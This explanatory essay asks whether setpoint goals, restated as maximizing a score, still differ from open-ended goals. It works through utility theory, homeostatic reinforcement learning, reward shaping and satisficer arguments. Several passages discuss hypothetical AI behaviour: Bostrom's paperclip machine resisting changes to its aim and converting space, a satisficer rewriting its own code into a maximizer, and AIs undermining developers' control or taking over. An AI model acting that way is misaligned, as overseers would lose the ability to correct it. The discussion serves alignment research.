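# Does restating a setpoint goal as maximization erase the difference between bounded and open-ended goals?

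## Target-valued goals and how they become maximization

A setpoint goal is a goal of bringing a quantity to a particular value and keeping it there, so too much is as much a failure as too little. A thermostat set to 20°C, the usual example, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and a room at 30°C misses the target. Living bodies regulate their temperature, blood sugar and water in much the same way, which biologists call homeostasis. An open-ended goal is one for which every outcome could be improved by having more of something. The standard example comes from the philosopher Bostrom, who imagined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* a machine, far more intelligent than any human, whose sole aim is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Bostrom expected it to resist any attempt to alter its aim, and to turn first the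 Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

One line of algebra can turn a thermostat's goal into a maximization. This complicates the seemingly obvious explanation for why nobody expects a thermostat to behave like a paperclip maximizer, which is that a room can be warm enough but a maximizer can never have enough paperclips.

### The rewrite

If a room's temperature is x, give it the score −|x − 20|, where |x − 20| is the size of the gap between x and 20 in either direction. A room at 17 or 23 degrees scores −3. A room at 20 degrees scores 0 and every other temperature scores less, so "hold the room at 20" and "make this score as high as possible" pick out the same temperature. In the same way, for any quantity x and any target x\*, "hold x at x\*" becomes "maximize −|x − x\*|". We will call this the rewrite. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning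 for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, prove a version of it for animals, with reward defined as a reduction in the distance between the body's state and its setpoint.

The formula is a little more specific than the instruction it replaces. "Hold the room at 20" specifies the best temperature, but not whether 17 is exactly as bad as 23. Someone who minds cold twice as much as heat would score 17 at −6 and 23 at −3. Someone content with anything from 19 to 21 would score that whole range 0 and measure other temperatures from its nearer edge, so 17 and 23 would both score −2. These goals rank temperatures differently, but each can be restated as maximizing a score.

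The paperclip machine's goal is already a maximization, with the number of paperclips, n, as its score. Both machines now maximize a score, but the scores have different shapes. The thermostat's score peaks at 20 and falls on both sides, while the paperclip machine's rises without limit as n grows.

### Utility, reward and return

Decision theorists call a score of this kind a utility function. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent (whatever does the choosing) prefers outcomes with higher numbers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a boiler repair is equally likely to leave the room at 20 degrees or at 15, its expected utility on the thermostat's score is half of 0 plus half of −5, or −2.5.

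The requirements for having a utility function are weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that any ranking of a finite set of options can be represented as maximizing utility if it meets two conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, must rank C at least as high as A (transitivity). Ranking temperatures by their closeness to 20 degrees meets both conditions, and so does an arbitrary ranking, such as alphabetical order by name.

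According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), some philosophers think such a number measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others think it is only a convenient way of representing preferences. An ordinary thermostat fits the second description better. It compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch, but it contains no list of temperatures and their scores.

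Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, scores the agent after each step with a number called the reward. The agent's task is to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Suppose that a room starts at 17 degrees and warms by a degree an hour, and that the reward each hour is minus the distance from 20. The rewards are −3, −2, −1 and then 0 for as long as the room stays at 20. Their plain sum is −6. With γ at 0.9, the return is −3 − 1.8 − 0.81, or −5.61. A stronger heater that reached 20 within the first hour would raise the return to −3, and a room that started at 20 and stayed there would have a return of 0, the highest possible.

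Discounting also makes the paperclip machine's return finite, but a finite return doesn't mean the agent has nothing left to gain. If the machine makes one paperclip an hour forever and gets a reward of 1 for each, the undiscounted sum is infinite. With γ at 0.9, the sum is exactly 10. A machine that made two paperclips an hour would get 20, and one that made a thousand would get 10,000.

### What can change without changing any choice

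The thermostat's best score is 0 and all its other scores are negative, but these signs don't meaningfully distinguish it from a machine that accumulates positive numbers. Adding 100 to every score gives the thermostat 100 at 20 degrees and 97 at 17 or 23, and all its choices stay the same. Any argument about what remains after the rewrite has to rest on features of the utility function that carry information about the agent, not on accidents of notation such as the sign of a score.

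How much of the scoring is just notation depends on whether the outcomes are certain. If the agent always knows the outcome of each option, its choices depend only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation (one that never reverses two scores or makes unequal scores equal) leaves them unchanged. For example, squaring the distance from 20 changes the scores at 17, 20 and 23 from −3, 0 and −3 to −9, 0 and −9, but an agent choosing among known temperatures would behave identically.

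When outcomes are uncertain, however, two scores can both be faithful versions of "hold the room at 20", rank every temperature in the same order, and still lead to opposite actions. The cheap repair has an even chance of leaving the room at 20 degrees or 15, while leaving the boiler alone gives a certain 17. If the agent scores by plain distance from 20, the repair is worth −2.5 and the certain 17 is worth −3, so it takes the repair. If it scores by squared distance, the repair is worth half of −25, or −12.5, and the certain 17 is worth −9, so it leaves the boiler alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. With utilities of 10 for being dry without the umbrella, 5 for being dry but carrying it and 0 for being wet, taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2,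 which keep the same order, leaving it at home wins by 4.4 to 4.

Under risk, a much narrower set of changes preserves the ranking of options. We can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, so that u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0. Expected utilities then change by the same formula, so their order stays the same. If we double every distance score and add 100, the repair is worth 95 and the certain 17 is worth 94, so the repair still ranks higher. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind, and it rescales the thermostat's scores too. In Fahrenheit the target is 68 and a room at 17°C reads 62.6, so its score is −5.4, which is the old −3 multiplied by 9/5.

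Only rescaling a utility function u to au + b, with a positive, preserves all the agent's preferences between gambles. Denti's MIT course note *Expected Utility* (2015) covers the proof, which uses a way of measuring utility that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The method first fixes the scores of a good outcome and a bad one, say 20 degrees and 15. It then identifies the chance of 20, with 15 as the alternative, that the agent would find exactly as attractive as a certain 17. An agent that scores temperatures by their distance from 20 needs a 40% chance, while one that uses squared distance needs 64%. The agent's choices determine this percentage, which fixes where the score for 17 lies between the other two. Only those two scores can be chosen freely, and choosing them sets a and b.

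In reinforcement learning, adding the constant to the utility of the whole outcome preserves the agent's preferences, but adding it to the reward at every step can change them if the agent can affect how many steps there are. Suppose a room is stuck at 17 degrees for ten more hours and the agent can end the episode at once. Without discounting, continuing is worth −30 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops. Adding 5 to every hourly reward makes continuing worth 20, so the agent continues.

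### Three things "bounded" can mean

Writers on AI often call setpoint goals bounded and paperclip goals unbounded, but they use the word for at least three different properties.

People sometimes call a goal bounded because it has a best outcome that the agent can reach. Such a goal is satiable, meaning that the agent wants nothing further once it reaches that outcome. The thermostat's goal seems satiable, because a room can be at 20 degrees. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the human example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people with enough air to breathe keep a growing stockpile of canisters at home.

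In decision theory, "bounded" more often means that utility has a ceiling, whether or not any outcome reaches it. A clearer term for this is "bounded above". For example, a paperclip machine could have a utility of n/(n + 1) for n paperclips, instead of n. One paperclip is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, ninety-nine are worth 0.99, and no number is ever worth 1. Every additional paperclip is still an improvement, so the goal remains open-ended. Decision theorists have wanted a ceiling for reasons unrelated to restraint. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. If the units are dollars, one can avoid the paradox by supposing that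 each extra dollar matters less than the last. That solution is unavailable if they are units of utility. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that utility functions ought to be bounded, which dissolves the paradox. A satiable goal always has a ceiling, which is the utility of its best outcome, but the n/(n + 1) machine shows that a goal with a ceiling need not be satiable.

The third property is a limit on the resources a goal can use, so that satisfying it takes few of them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to assign its work a high score. Developers can grant that with almost no resources, and the post recommends that they do so for as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. Its author does not expect this to work indefinitely, and thinks AIs vastly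 more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control even if their unintended wants took few resources to satisfy. A goal can also be satiable and still require vast resources. An AI might want nothing beyond one galaxy, but the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that this limit would do little to reassure people who live in that galaxy.

All three goals may need to be met repeatedly. A person's need for novelty may be satisfied today and return tomorrow, and a room that is at 20 degrees now will cool overnight. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas describes such goals as bounded at any one moment but potentially unbounded across time.

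### Why it matters, and five answers

Pihlakas also represents the view that bounded goals are safer. On this view, an AI tasked with making 100 paperclips makes about 100 and then rests, as long as its other needs are in a comfortable range. It has little reason to push one objective to an extreme, since overshooting is itself a failure, and little reason to resist an operator who shuts it down or gives it a new target. Yet the formula Pihlakas suggests for such goals is a weighted sum of the negative squared distances from each objective's setpoint. An AI built this way would be maximizing a utility function, just as the paperclip maximizer does, so a sceptic may fairly ask what difference the setpoints make. If they make none, designers who choose a target over a maximum for the sake of safety are fooling themselves. For the setpoints to help, they must have some feature that survives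 being restated as maximization, and the hoped-for safety must depend on that feature.

There are five answers to whether bounded and open-ended goals still differ once both are written as maximization. The first is that no difference in kind remains, since every coherent goal is the maximization of something, including the goal of a satisficer (an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level and does not look for the best). The second is that a setpoint goal is satiable, meaning it has a reachable best outcome at which the agent wants nothing further, while an open-ended goal has none. The third is that the difference lies in concavity, the property of a utility function in which each further unit adds no more than the last. With diminishing returns, long-shot gambles for huge gains become unattractive. On the fourth view, a goal is bounded to the extent that more money, energy or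 computing power would not raise the highest expected utility the agent can secure. The fifth distinguishes agents by how they compute instead of by their utility functions, because a device that corrects an error and a device that searches every available option for the best one may be described by the same utility function but work differently.

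## The rewrite in homeostatic reinforcement learning

Psychologists treated reward as the relief of a bodily need long before reinforcement learning existed. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull proposed that a hungry rat finds food rewarding because food reduces its hunger. He used the word "drive" for the state that moves the rat to act, and his drive-reduction theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Critics then pointed to facts the theory could not explain. Animals eat and drink before they are short of anything. A light that predicts food becomes rewarding, as money does for people, although neither relieves hunger. Food injected into a vein relieves hunger, but animals do not find it rewarding.

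*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) revived the idea by combining it with reinforcement learning, and the two developed it further in 2014. Biologists' feedback models assume that an animal detects a gap between its internal state and a setpoint and acts to close it, but they do not explain how the animal learns where food is or how to get it. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns such things from reward, but it takes the reward as given. In the combined model, the state of the body determines the reward, and a learning algorithm uses that reward to learn how to act. Keramati and Gutkin also thought this avoided a circular definition, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, because it ties reward to physiological stability, which biologists can observe.

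### Drive and reward

Let H be the list of the body's regulated variables h₁, h₂ and so on (glucose, temperature, water), and let h\*ᵢ be the setpoint of each. The drive is

D(H) = (Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

In words, take the gap between each variable and its setpoint, raise each gap to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. The drive is 0 when every variable is at its setpoint and positive everywhere else. The reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

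r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Suppose water is the only variable and the drive is the size of the gap. An animal that is 4 units short and drinks 3 gets a reward of 3. If it then drinks 2 more, it goes from 1 unit short to 1 unit over and gets a reward of 0. If it drinks 1 more, it is 2 units over and gets a reward of −1.

The exponents n and m determine how gaps in different variables combine. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so an animal 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16), or 5. When both are 1, the drive is the sum of the gaps, or 7. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) correctly give m = n = 2 as the Euclidean case. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper gives m = n = 1, which is a slip, because those values give the Euclidean distance only if the body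 has a single variable.

The two papers also give different conditions for exponents that fit real animals, m > n > 2 in the 2011 paper and n > m > 1 in the 2014 paper. Only the 2014 condition produces the behaviour that both papers describe, such as a hungrier animal finding the same mouthful more rewarding. With one variable, the drive is the gap raised to the power n/m. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the gap squared, so a mouthful that narrows the gap from 4 to 3 gives a reward of 7 and one that narrows it from 1 to 0 gives a reward of 1. If n is 3 and m is 6, which the 2011 condition allows, the drive is the square root of the gap. The first mouthful then gives a reward of about 0.27 and the second a reward of 1, so food would be most rewarding to an animal that was almost full. The 2014 condition also makes the agent averse to risk.

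This definition of reward answers two of the objections to Hull. A learning algorithm passes value back from the food to the light that predicts it, so the light becomes worth seeking even though it doesn't reduce any drive. As for injected food, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate, before digestion, how much a mouthful will reduce the drive. Injected food has no taste, so the estimate is zero. Saccharin tastes nourishing but isn't, so the estimate is too high. They acknowledge that their theorem holds only when these estimates are unbiased.

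Researchers still use this reward. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) multiplies the fall in drive by a constant, β, which doesn't change any choices as long as it is positive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) also makes the reward proportional to the fall in drive.

### The theorem

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when γ is below 1, a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards if and only if it minimizes the discounted sum of the drives. An agent that maximizes reward therefore keeps its body as close to the setpoint as it can.

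In the earlier example, a slow heater warms a room from 17 degrees to 20 by a degree an hour. With minus the distance from 20 as the reward and γ at 0.9, its return was −5.61, and the faster heater's was −3. If the reward is instead the fall in that distance, the slow heater gets 1 in each of the three hours, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The fast heater gets 3 in the first hour, for a return of 3. Both returns are now positive, but the fast heater still does better.

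The general proof only requires collecting terms. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on up to D_T at the end. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(D_T₋₁ − D_T).

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. D₁ has a minus sign in the first bracket and a plus sign in the second, where γ multiplies it, so its net contribution is −(1 − γ)D₁. The net contribution of D₂ is −(1 − γ)γD₂, and so on. The return is therefore

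D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

If the path ends at the setpoint, D_T is 0 and the last term disappears. The return is then the starting drive, D₀, minus a fixed fraction, 1 − γ, of the discounted sum of drives along the way. The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering that sum. This holds for any drive that is 0 at the setpoint, whatever the exponents n and m.

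Here are four paths that start with a drive of 4 and end at the setpoint.

| Drive at each step | Discounted sum of drives (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 0 → 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 → 1 → 0 | 1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 → 3 → 0 | 3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 4 → 6 → 0 | 6 | 3.4 | 4 |

With γ at 0.9, for instance, the agent gets 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 on the second path and 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 on the third. Each extra unit of drive at the middle step lowers the total discounted reward by 0.1.

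The return can never exceed D₀, because the formula only subtracts later drives from D₀, and drives are never negative. To get a return of D₀, the agent must reach the setpoint in one step and stay there. An animal that starts at its setpoint has a D₀ of 0, so no policy can give it a positive return. Starving itself so that it can eat later doesn't raise its return. If its drive rises from 0 to 4 and falls back to 0 on the next step, it gets a reward of −4 and then a discounted reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, for a return of −0.4.

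This ceiling exists only if the agent is penalized for every increase in the drive and rewarded only for decreases. Keramati and Gutkin model binge eating by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the state of the body. Their simulated agents then settled above the setpoint and ate more in total. With a squared drive, the bonus changes the reward for a bite of size K as much as raising the setpoint by T/(2K) would. But with the bonus, there is no ceiling if the body also burns what it eats. An agent that eats one unit and burns one unit ends where it began, so without discounting, the rewards and penalties for changes in drive cancel and the agent keeps the bonus. It can repeat this at every meal, so its return grows without limit even though its weight stays the same.

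### Why the equivalence needs discounting

With γ at 1, every path in the table has a return of 4. The factor 1 − γ is then 0, so the intermediate drives drop out of the formula and the return depends only on the first and last drives. An undiscounted agent would be indifferent between going straight to the setpoint and nearly dying first, provided it eventually reached the setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills between a drop-off point and a pickup point. Suppose every step down is a reward and every step up is a penalty of the same size. If all steps count equally, the total depends only on the heights of the two points, so all routes are equally good. If earlier steps count for more, the best route goes down at once, stays at the bottom for as long as possible and climbs only at the end. This route also has the lowest discounted sum of heights.

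They conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount at all. But the need for discounting comes from their choice of reward. If the reward at each step is minus the distance from the setpoint, an agent that doesn't discount (γ = 1) still prefers the fast heater, which gives a total reward of −3 instead of −6. Discounting is necessary for regulation only if the brain computes reward from changes in the drive rather than from its current level.

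Discounting also lets the model explain how animals act before a need arises, which addresses the remaining objection to Hull. In the 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin consider an animal at its normal temperature that gets a warning of cold. It can shiver in advance, which makes it too warm now but less cold later. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by 2 degrees for one step, and the drive is the square of the gap from normal. If the animal waits, its drive goes 0 → 0 → 4 → 0, and with γ at 0.9 its return is −0.36. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, its drive goes 0 → 1 → 1 → 0 and its return is −0.19. With γ at 1, both returns are 0, so it has no reason to prepare. When γ is just below 1, the best response is to shiver enough to warm up by about half the expected drop.

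Rats do something similar. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation, rats received a distinctive cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A regulating agent may even move away from its setpoint temporarily to spend less time away from it overall. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which the body raises its temperature to help clear an infection.

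The theorem is about the best policy, but an agent that is still learning may regulate itself without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin simulated learners that started with no knowledge and could move their internal state up or down one unit at a time. They report that these learners avoided extreme deviations even with γ = 1. Each step away from the setpoint brought an immediate penalty, so the learners became less likely to repeat it.

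### Where the proof stops

The proof in the 2014 paper covers only paths that end at the setpoint, although Keramati and Gutkin state the result in their main text for any policy. If an episode can stop elsewhere, the equivalence can fail. For example, the drive could go 4 → 0 → 1 or 4 → 3 → 0 in an episode that stops after two steps, with γ = 0.9. By the discounted sum of drives, the first path is better regulation (0.9 versus 3), but its return is lower (3.1 versus 3.7). This happens because the last term of the formula, γᵀ⁻¹D_T, lowers the return by as much as if the agent stayed at its final drive forever. If it did stay there, the path that ends 1 unit from the setpoint would be worse than the one that ends on it.

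The restriction matters less when the agent's life has no fixed end. As T grows, γᵀ⁻¹ shrinks towards 0, and so does the last term if the drive stays bounded. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, prove the equivalence for an agent acting in continuous time with no final moment. In their model, the return equals d + ln(γ)·J, where d is the current drive and J is the discounted total of all future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative when γ is below 1, a higher return again means a lower J. In the earlier model, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its setpoint can stop for good. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent a body that drifts by itself, so it has to keep finding food and rest.

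Keramati and Gutkin also write that their results on discounting hold for any form of it, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Their proof uses powers of γ, though, and the exact equivalence does not carry over. Hyperbolic discounting still favours early relief, but maximizing reward and minimizing deviation can require different policies. For example, with hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the path 4 → 2 → 0 → 0 has a smaller discounted sum of drives than 4 → 0 → 5 → 0 (2 against 2.5), but also a smaller return (3 against about 3.17).

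### Reward shaping and running totals

Engineers often guide a learning agent with extra rewards, such as a small reward to a robot for moving closer to a door. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong if the robot learns to collect the reward repeatedly by walking back and forth. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged if they take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole path, these rewards cancel except for the terms for the start and end states.

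Yoshida and colleagues note that work from 2024 relates the homeostatic reward to this result. The link is easy to see if the potential is minus the drive. The shaping reward is then Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, which differs from the homeostatic reward only by a factor of γ. In full,

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁.

The part in brackets is pure shaping and cannot affect which policy is best. The other part is a penalty proportional to the distance from the setpoint, which is the plain rewrite of "hold x at x\*". The homeostatic reward is therefore the rewrite plus shaping, so the theorem follows from the 1999 result. Only the penalty makes the return depend on the agent's route. Without it, the paths 4 → 1 → 0 and 4 → 3 → 0 would both have a return of 4, even with γ at 0.9.

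Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, arrived at the same reward from a different problem. They observe that standard reinforcement learning suits tasks of the form "do something as much as possible" but is awkward for tasks such as collecting exactly three apples. They therefore let the agent see a running total, which they call its stock, and the designer chooses a function f that scores the final total. They prove that, for a broad class of such functions, a suitable reward at each step turns the task into ordinary reward maximization. Without discounting, that reward is the change in f at that step.

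In the three-apple example, the stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and f is minus the stock's distance from 0. The agent gets 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for the fourth. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that Keramati and Gutkin used the same construction in 2011, but the agents' objectives differ. The apple collector's objective depends only on how close its final total is to the target, and Ávila Pires and colleagues rescale the stock at each step so that this stays true with discounting. The route to that total doesn't matter when the task is to end up with three apples, but ignoring the route would be fatal for an animal, which cannot recover once its body temperature has passed about 45°C.

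### The same algebra for a paperclip machine

The theorem proves that the animal's regulating policy can be described equally accurately as maximizing reward or as minimizing deviation from a setpoint. This does not support the further conclusion that regulation is just another case of getting as much as possible of something, because the algebra works equally well for an agent with no setpoint.

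If D is minus the number of paperclips in existence, the fall in D at each step is the number of paperclips made in that step. Collecting terms as before shows that a machine that maximizes the discounted sum of new paperclips also maximizes the discounted sum of its stock. The machine that makes one an hour had a return of 10. If it starts with none, the other side of the equation is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + …), which is also 10. The construction used by Ávila Pires and colleagues also works for both bounded and open-ended goals. If f is the total itself instead of minus its distance from a target, their formula gives the agent a reward of 1 for every apple, however many it already has.

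In each case, the algebra relates two ways of scoring the same goal and preserves whether that goal is bounded or open-ended. The return from reducing a drive has a ceiling because a drive cannot fall below 0. An animal that starts 4 units short of water can never get a return above 4, no matter how much water it controls. A paperclip machine has no such limit, since it can always raise its return by working faster.

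## The view that no difference in kind remains

On the first of the five views, the thermostat and the paperclip machine are both maximizers and differ only in what they maximize. The case for this view starts with a theorem about consistent preferences. Further support comes from the fact that a maximization goal can also be restated as a setpoint goal, and from an argument that an agent willing to settle for "enough" may have reason to turn itself into one that won't.

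### What the theorem requires

An agent's choices between gambles determine its utility function only if they are consistent in the sense defined by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. As with guaranteed outcomes, the agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its ranking of them must be transitive. Its preferences must also satisfy continuity. If it ranks 20 degrees above 17 and 17 above 15, it must consider some gamble between 20 and 15 exactly as good as a guaranteed 17. The last condition is independence, which means that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not change which one the agent prefers. If it prefers 20 degrees to 17, it must also prefer an even chance of 20 or 15 to an even chance of 17 or 15, since both gambles carry the same chance of 15. An agent that meets all four conditions has a utility function and always prefers the option with the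 highest expected utility.

These conditions don't restrict what the agent wants or how much of it. Preferring 20 degrees to 25 is as consistent as preferring a thousand paperclips to a hundred. An online essay, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, concludes that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected utility maximizer. If so, a designer who gives a machine a target is still building a maximizer, unless the machine breaks one of the conditions.

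An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and gain nothing. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo discusses an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start and $150 poorer. A heating system would waste fuel in the same way if it preferred 19 degrees to 17, 21 to 19 and 17 to 21. Consistent preferences prevent this kind of loss, which a target alone does not, and an agent with consistent preferences has a utility function.

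### A target beyond reach

Suppose an engineer, worried about a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, gives it a target of 10⁵⁰ paperclips instead. Its score becomes −|n − 10⁵⁰|, where n is the number of paperclips it makes. When n is below the target, this equals n − 10⁵⁰, which is the old score minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any choice, even between gambles, so the new machine behaves exactly like the old one unless it can make more than 10⁵⁰ paperclips.

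The machine almost certainly can't reach its target of about 10⁵⁰ paperclips. If each paperclip weighs about a gram, the entire mass of the Earth would make 6 × 10²⁷. The Milky Way, at very roughly a trillion times the mass of the Sun, would make about 2 × 10⁴⁵, so the machine would need some 50,000 galaxies of that size. Scoring it on the squared distance from the target would hardly restrain it, because the last paperclip made from the Milky Way would add only 0.002% less to the score than the first.

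The two machines would choose differently only in cases that neither will ever face. For example, the machine with the target would choose 10⁵⁰ paperclips over twice that number. The theorem covers such choices because, as Ngo points out, the preferences in it are hypothetical, not observed. The two machines therefore have different utility functions, but nobody could tell them apart by watching them work in one galaxy.

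The same confusion can arise with small numbers. In a workshop with enough wire for 100 paperclips, a machine whose goal is to make as many as possible and a machine whose goal is to make exactly 100 will both make 100. They behave differently only when someone brings in more wire.

Giving a machine a target does not guarantee restraint, since the target may be far beyond what the machine can achieve. A designer also has to compare the two, which is the starting point for the view that ties boundedness to resources. But the existence of such distant targets doesn't make a target of 100 paperclips equivalent to a maximum. In a world full of wire, a machine with that target stops making paperclips at 100, while a maximizer continues.

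### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

A satisficer seems to escape the theorem because it isn't looking for the best option. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that it may not remain a satisficer. His satisficer has a utility function but is content once its *expected* utility reaches a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough, so the agent doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

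Armstrong then supposes that the agent can change its own code. Writing U for utility and E for expected value, he compares two situations:

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

If a satisficer and a maximizer have the same information and the same options, then whenever they choose differently, the maximizer's choice has the higher expected utility, because that is how it chooses. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others penalize an agent for being a maximizer.) So a satisficer that could reach its target level by some complicated strategy could also turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this might be simpler. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have found a very good way to prohibit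 every variant of this trick.

The inequality shows that converting to a maximizer is at least as good as not converting, but this alone gives a satisficer no reason to convert, because an agent that already has enough is indifferent to having more. One reader asked why a satisficer whose prospects were good enough wouldn't remain one. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not.

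A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer would choose to become a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer who aims for an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since 9 is enough, so her expected total is half of 8 plus half of 9, or 8.5, which is below her level. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be half of 8 plus half of 10, or 9. That meets her level, so she converts.

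Another commenter replied that Sally could get the same result without changing her code if she chose a whole plan at the start and stuck to it. Armstrong accepted this, but took it to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. This is true on the game show, where only one plan reaches 9. If the consolation prize were 9 instead of 8, both plans would be good enough, so the planner could choose either, but a maximizer would still have to hold out for the 10.

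Sally's difficulty comes from violating independence. She is indifferent between 9 paperclips and 10, because both are enough. But she prefers a coin toss between 8 and 10 to one between 8 and 9, because only the first has an average that reaches her level. Before the toss she therefore wants her later self to refuse the 9, but after the toss she has no reason to. An agent that met the four conditions could not have this conflict.

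### Which agents the argument affects

Another comment on Armstrong's post traced the problem to the order in which his satisficer averages and caps. The satisficer averages the number of paperclips, x, over an option's possible outcomes and then caps the result at 9, which gives min(E[x], 9). The commenter thought it more natural to cap each outcome at 9 and then take the average, which gives E[min(x, 9)]. An agent that uses this second formula never values a tenth paperclip.

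The commenter tested the two rules on a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer is content with the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The agent that caps each outcome at nine paperclips values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

The table compares these agents with a plain maximizer and with an agent that has a true setpoint of nine, for which having ten paperclips is as bad as having eight.

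| Option | Maximizer: E[x] | Armstrong's satisficer: min(E[x], 9) | Capped outcomes: E[min(x, 9)] | Setpoint of 9: minus the expected distance from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 for certain | 10 | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | −1.8 |
| Game show, accepting the 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Game show, holding out for 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | −1 |
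| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about −19 |

On the game show, only Armstrong's satisficer has a reason to become a paperclip maximizer. The agent with capped outcomes gets 8.5 either way. If it might later face the long-shot gamble, it has a reason not to convert, because its new self would give up nine certain paperclips for almost nothing. The agent with the setpoint is worse off converting even on the game show. One of Armstrong's critics made a similar point with an agent whose utility is 1 for between 8 and 11 expected paperclips and 0 otherwise. That agent would strictly prefer to stay as it is, because a maximizer would overshoot the range.

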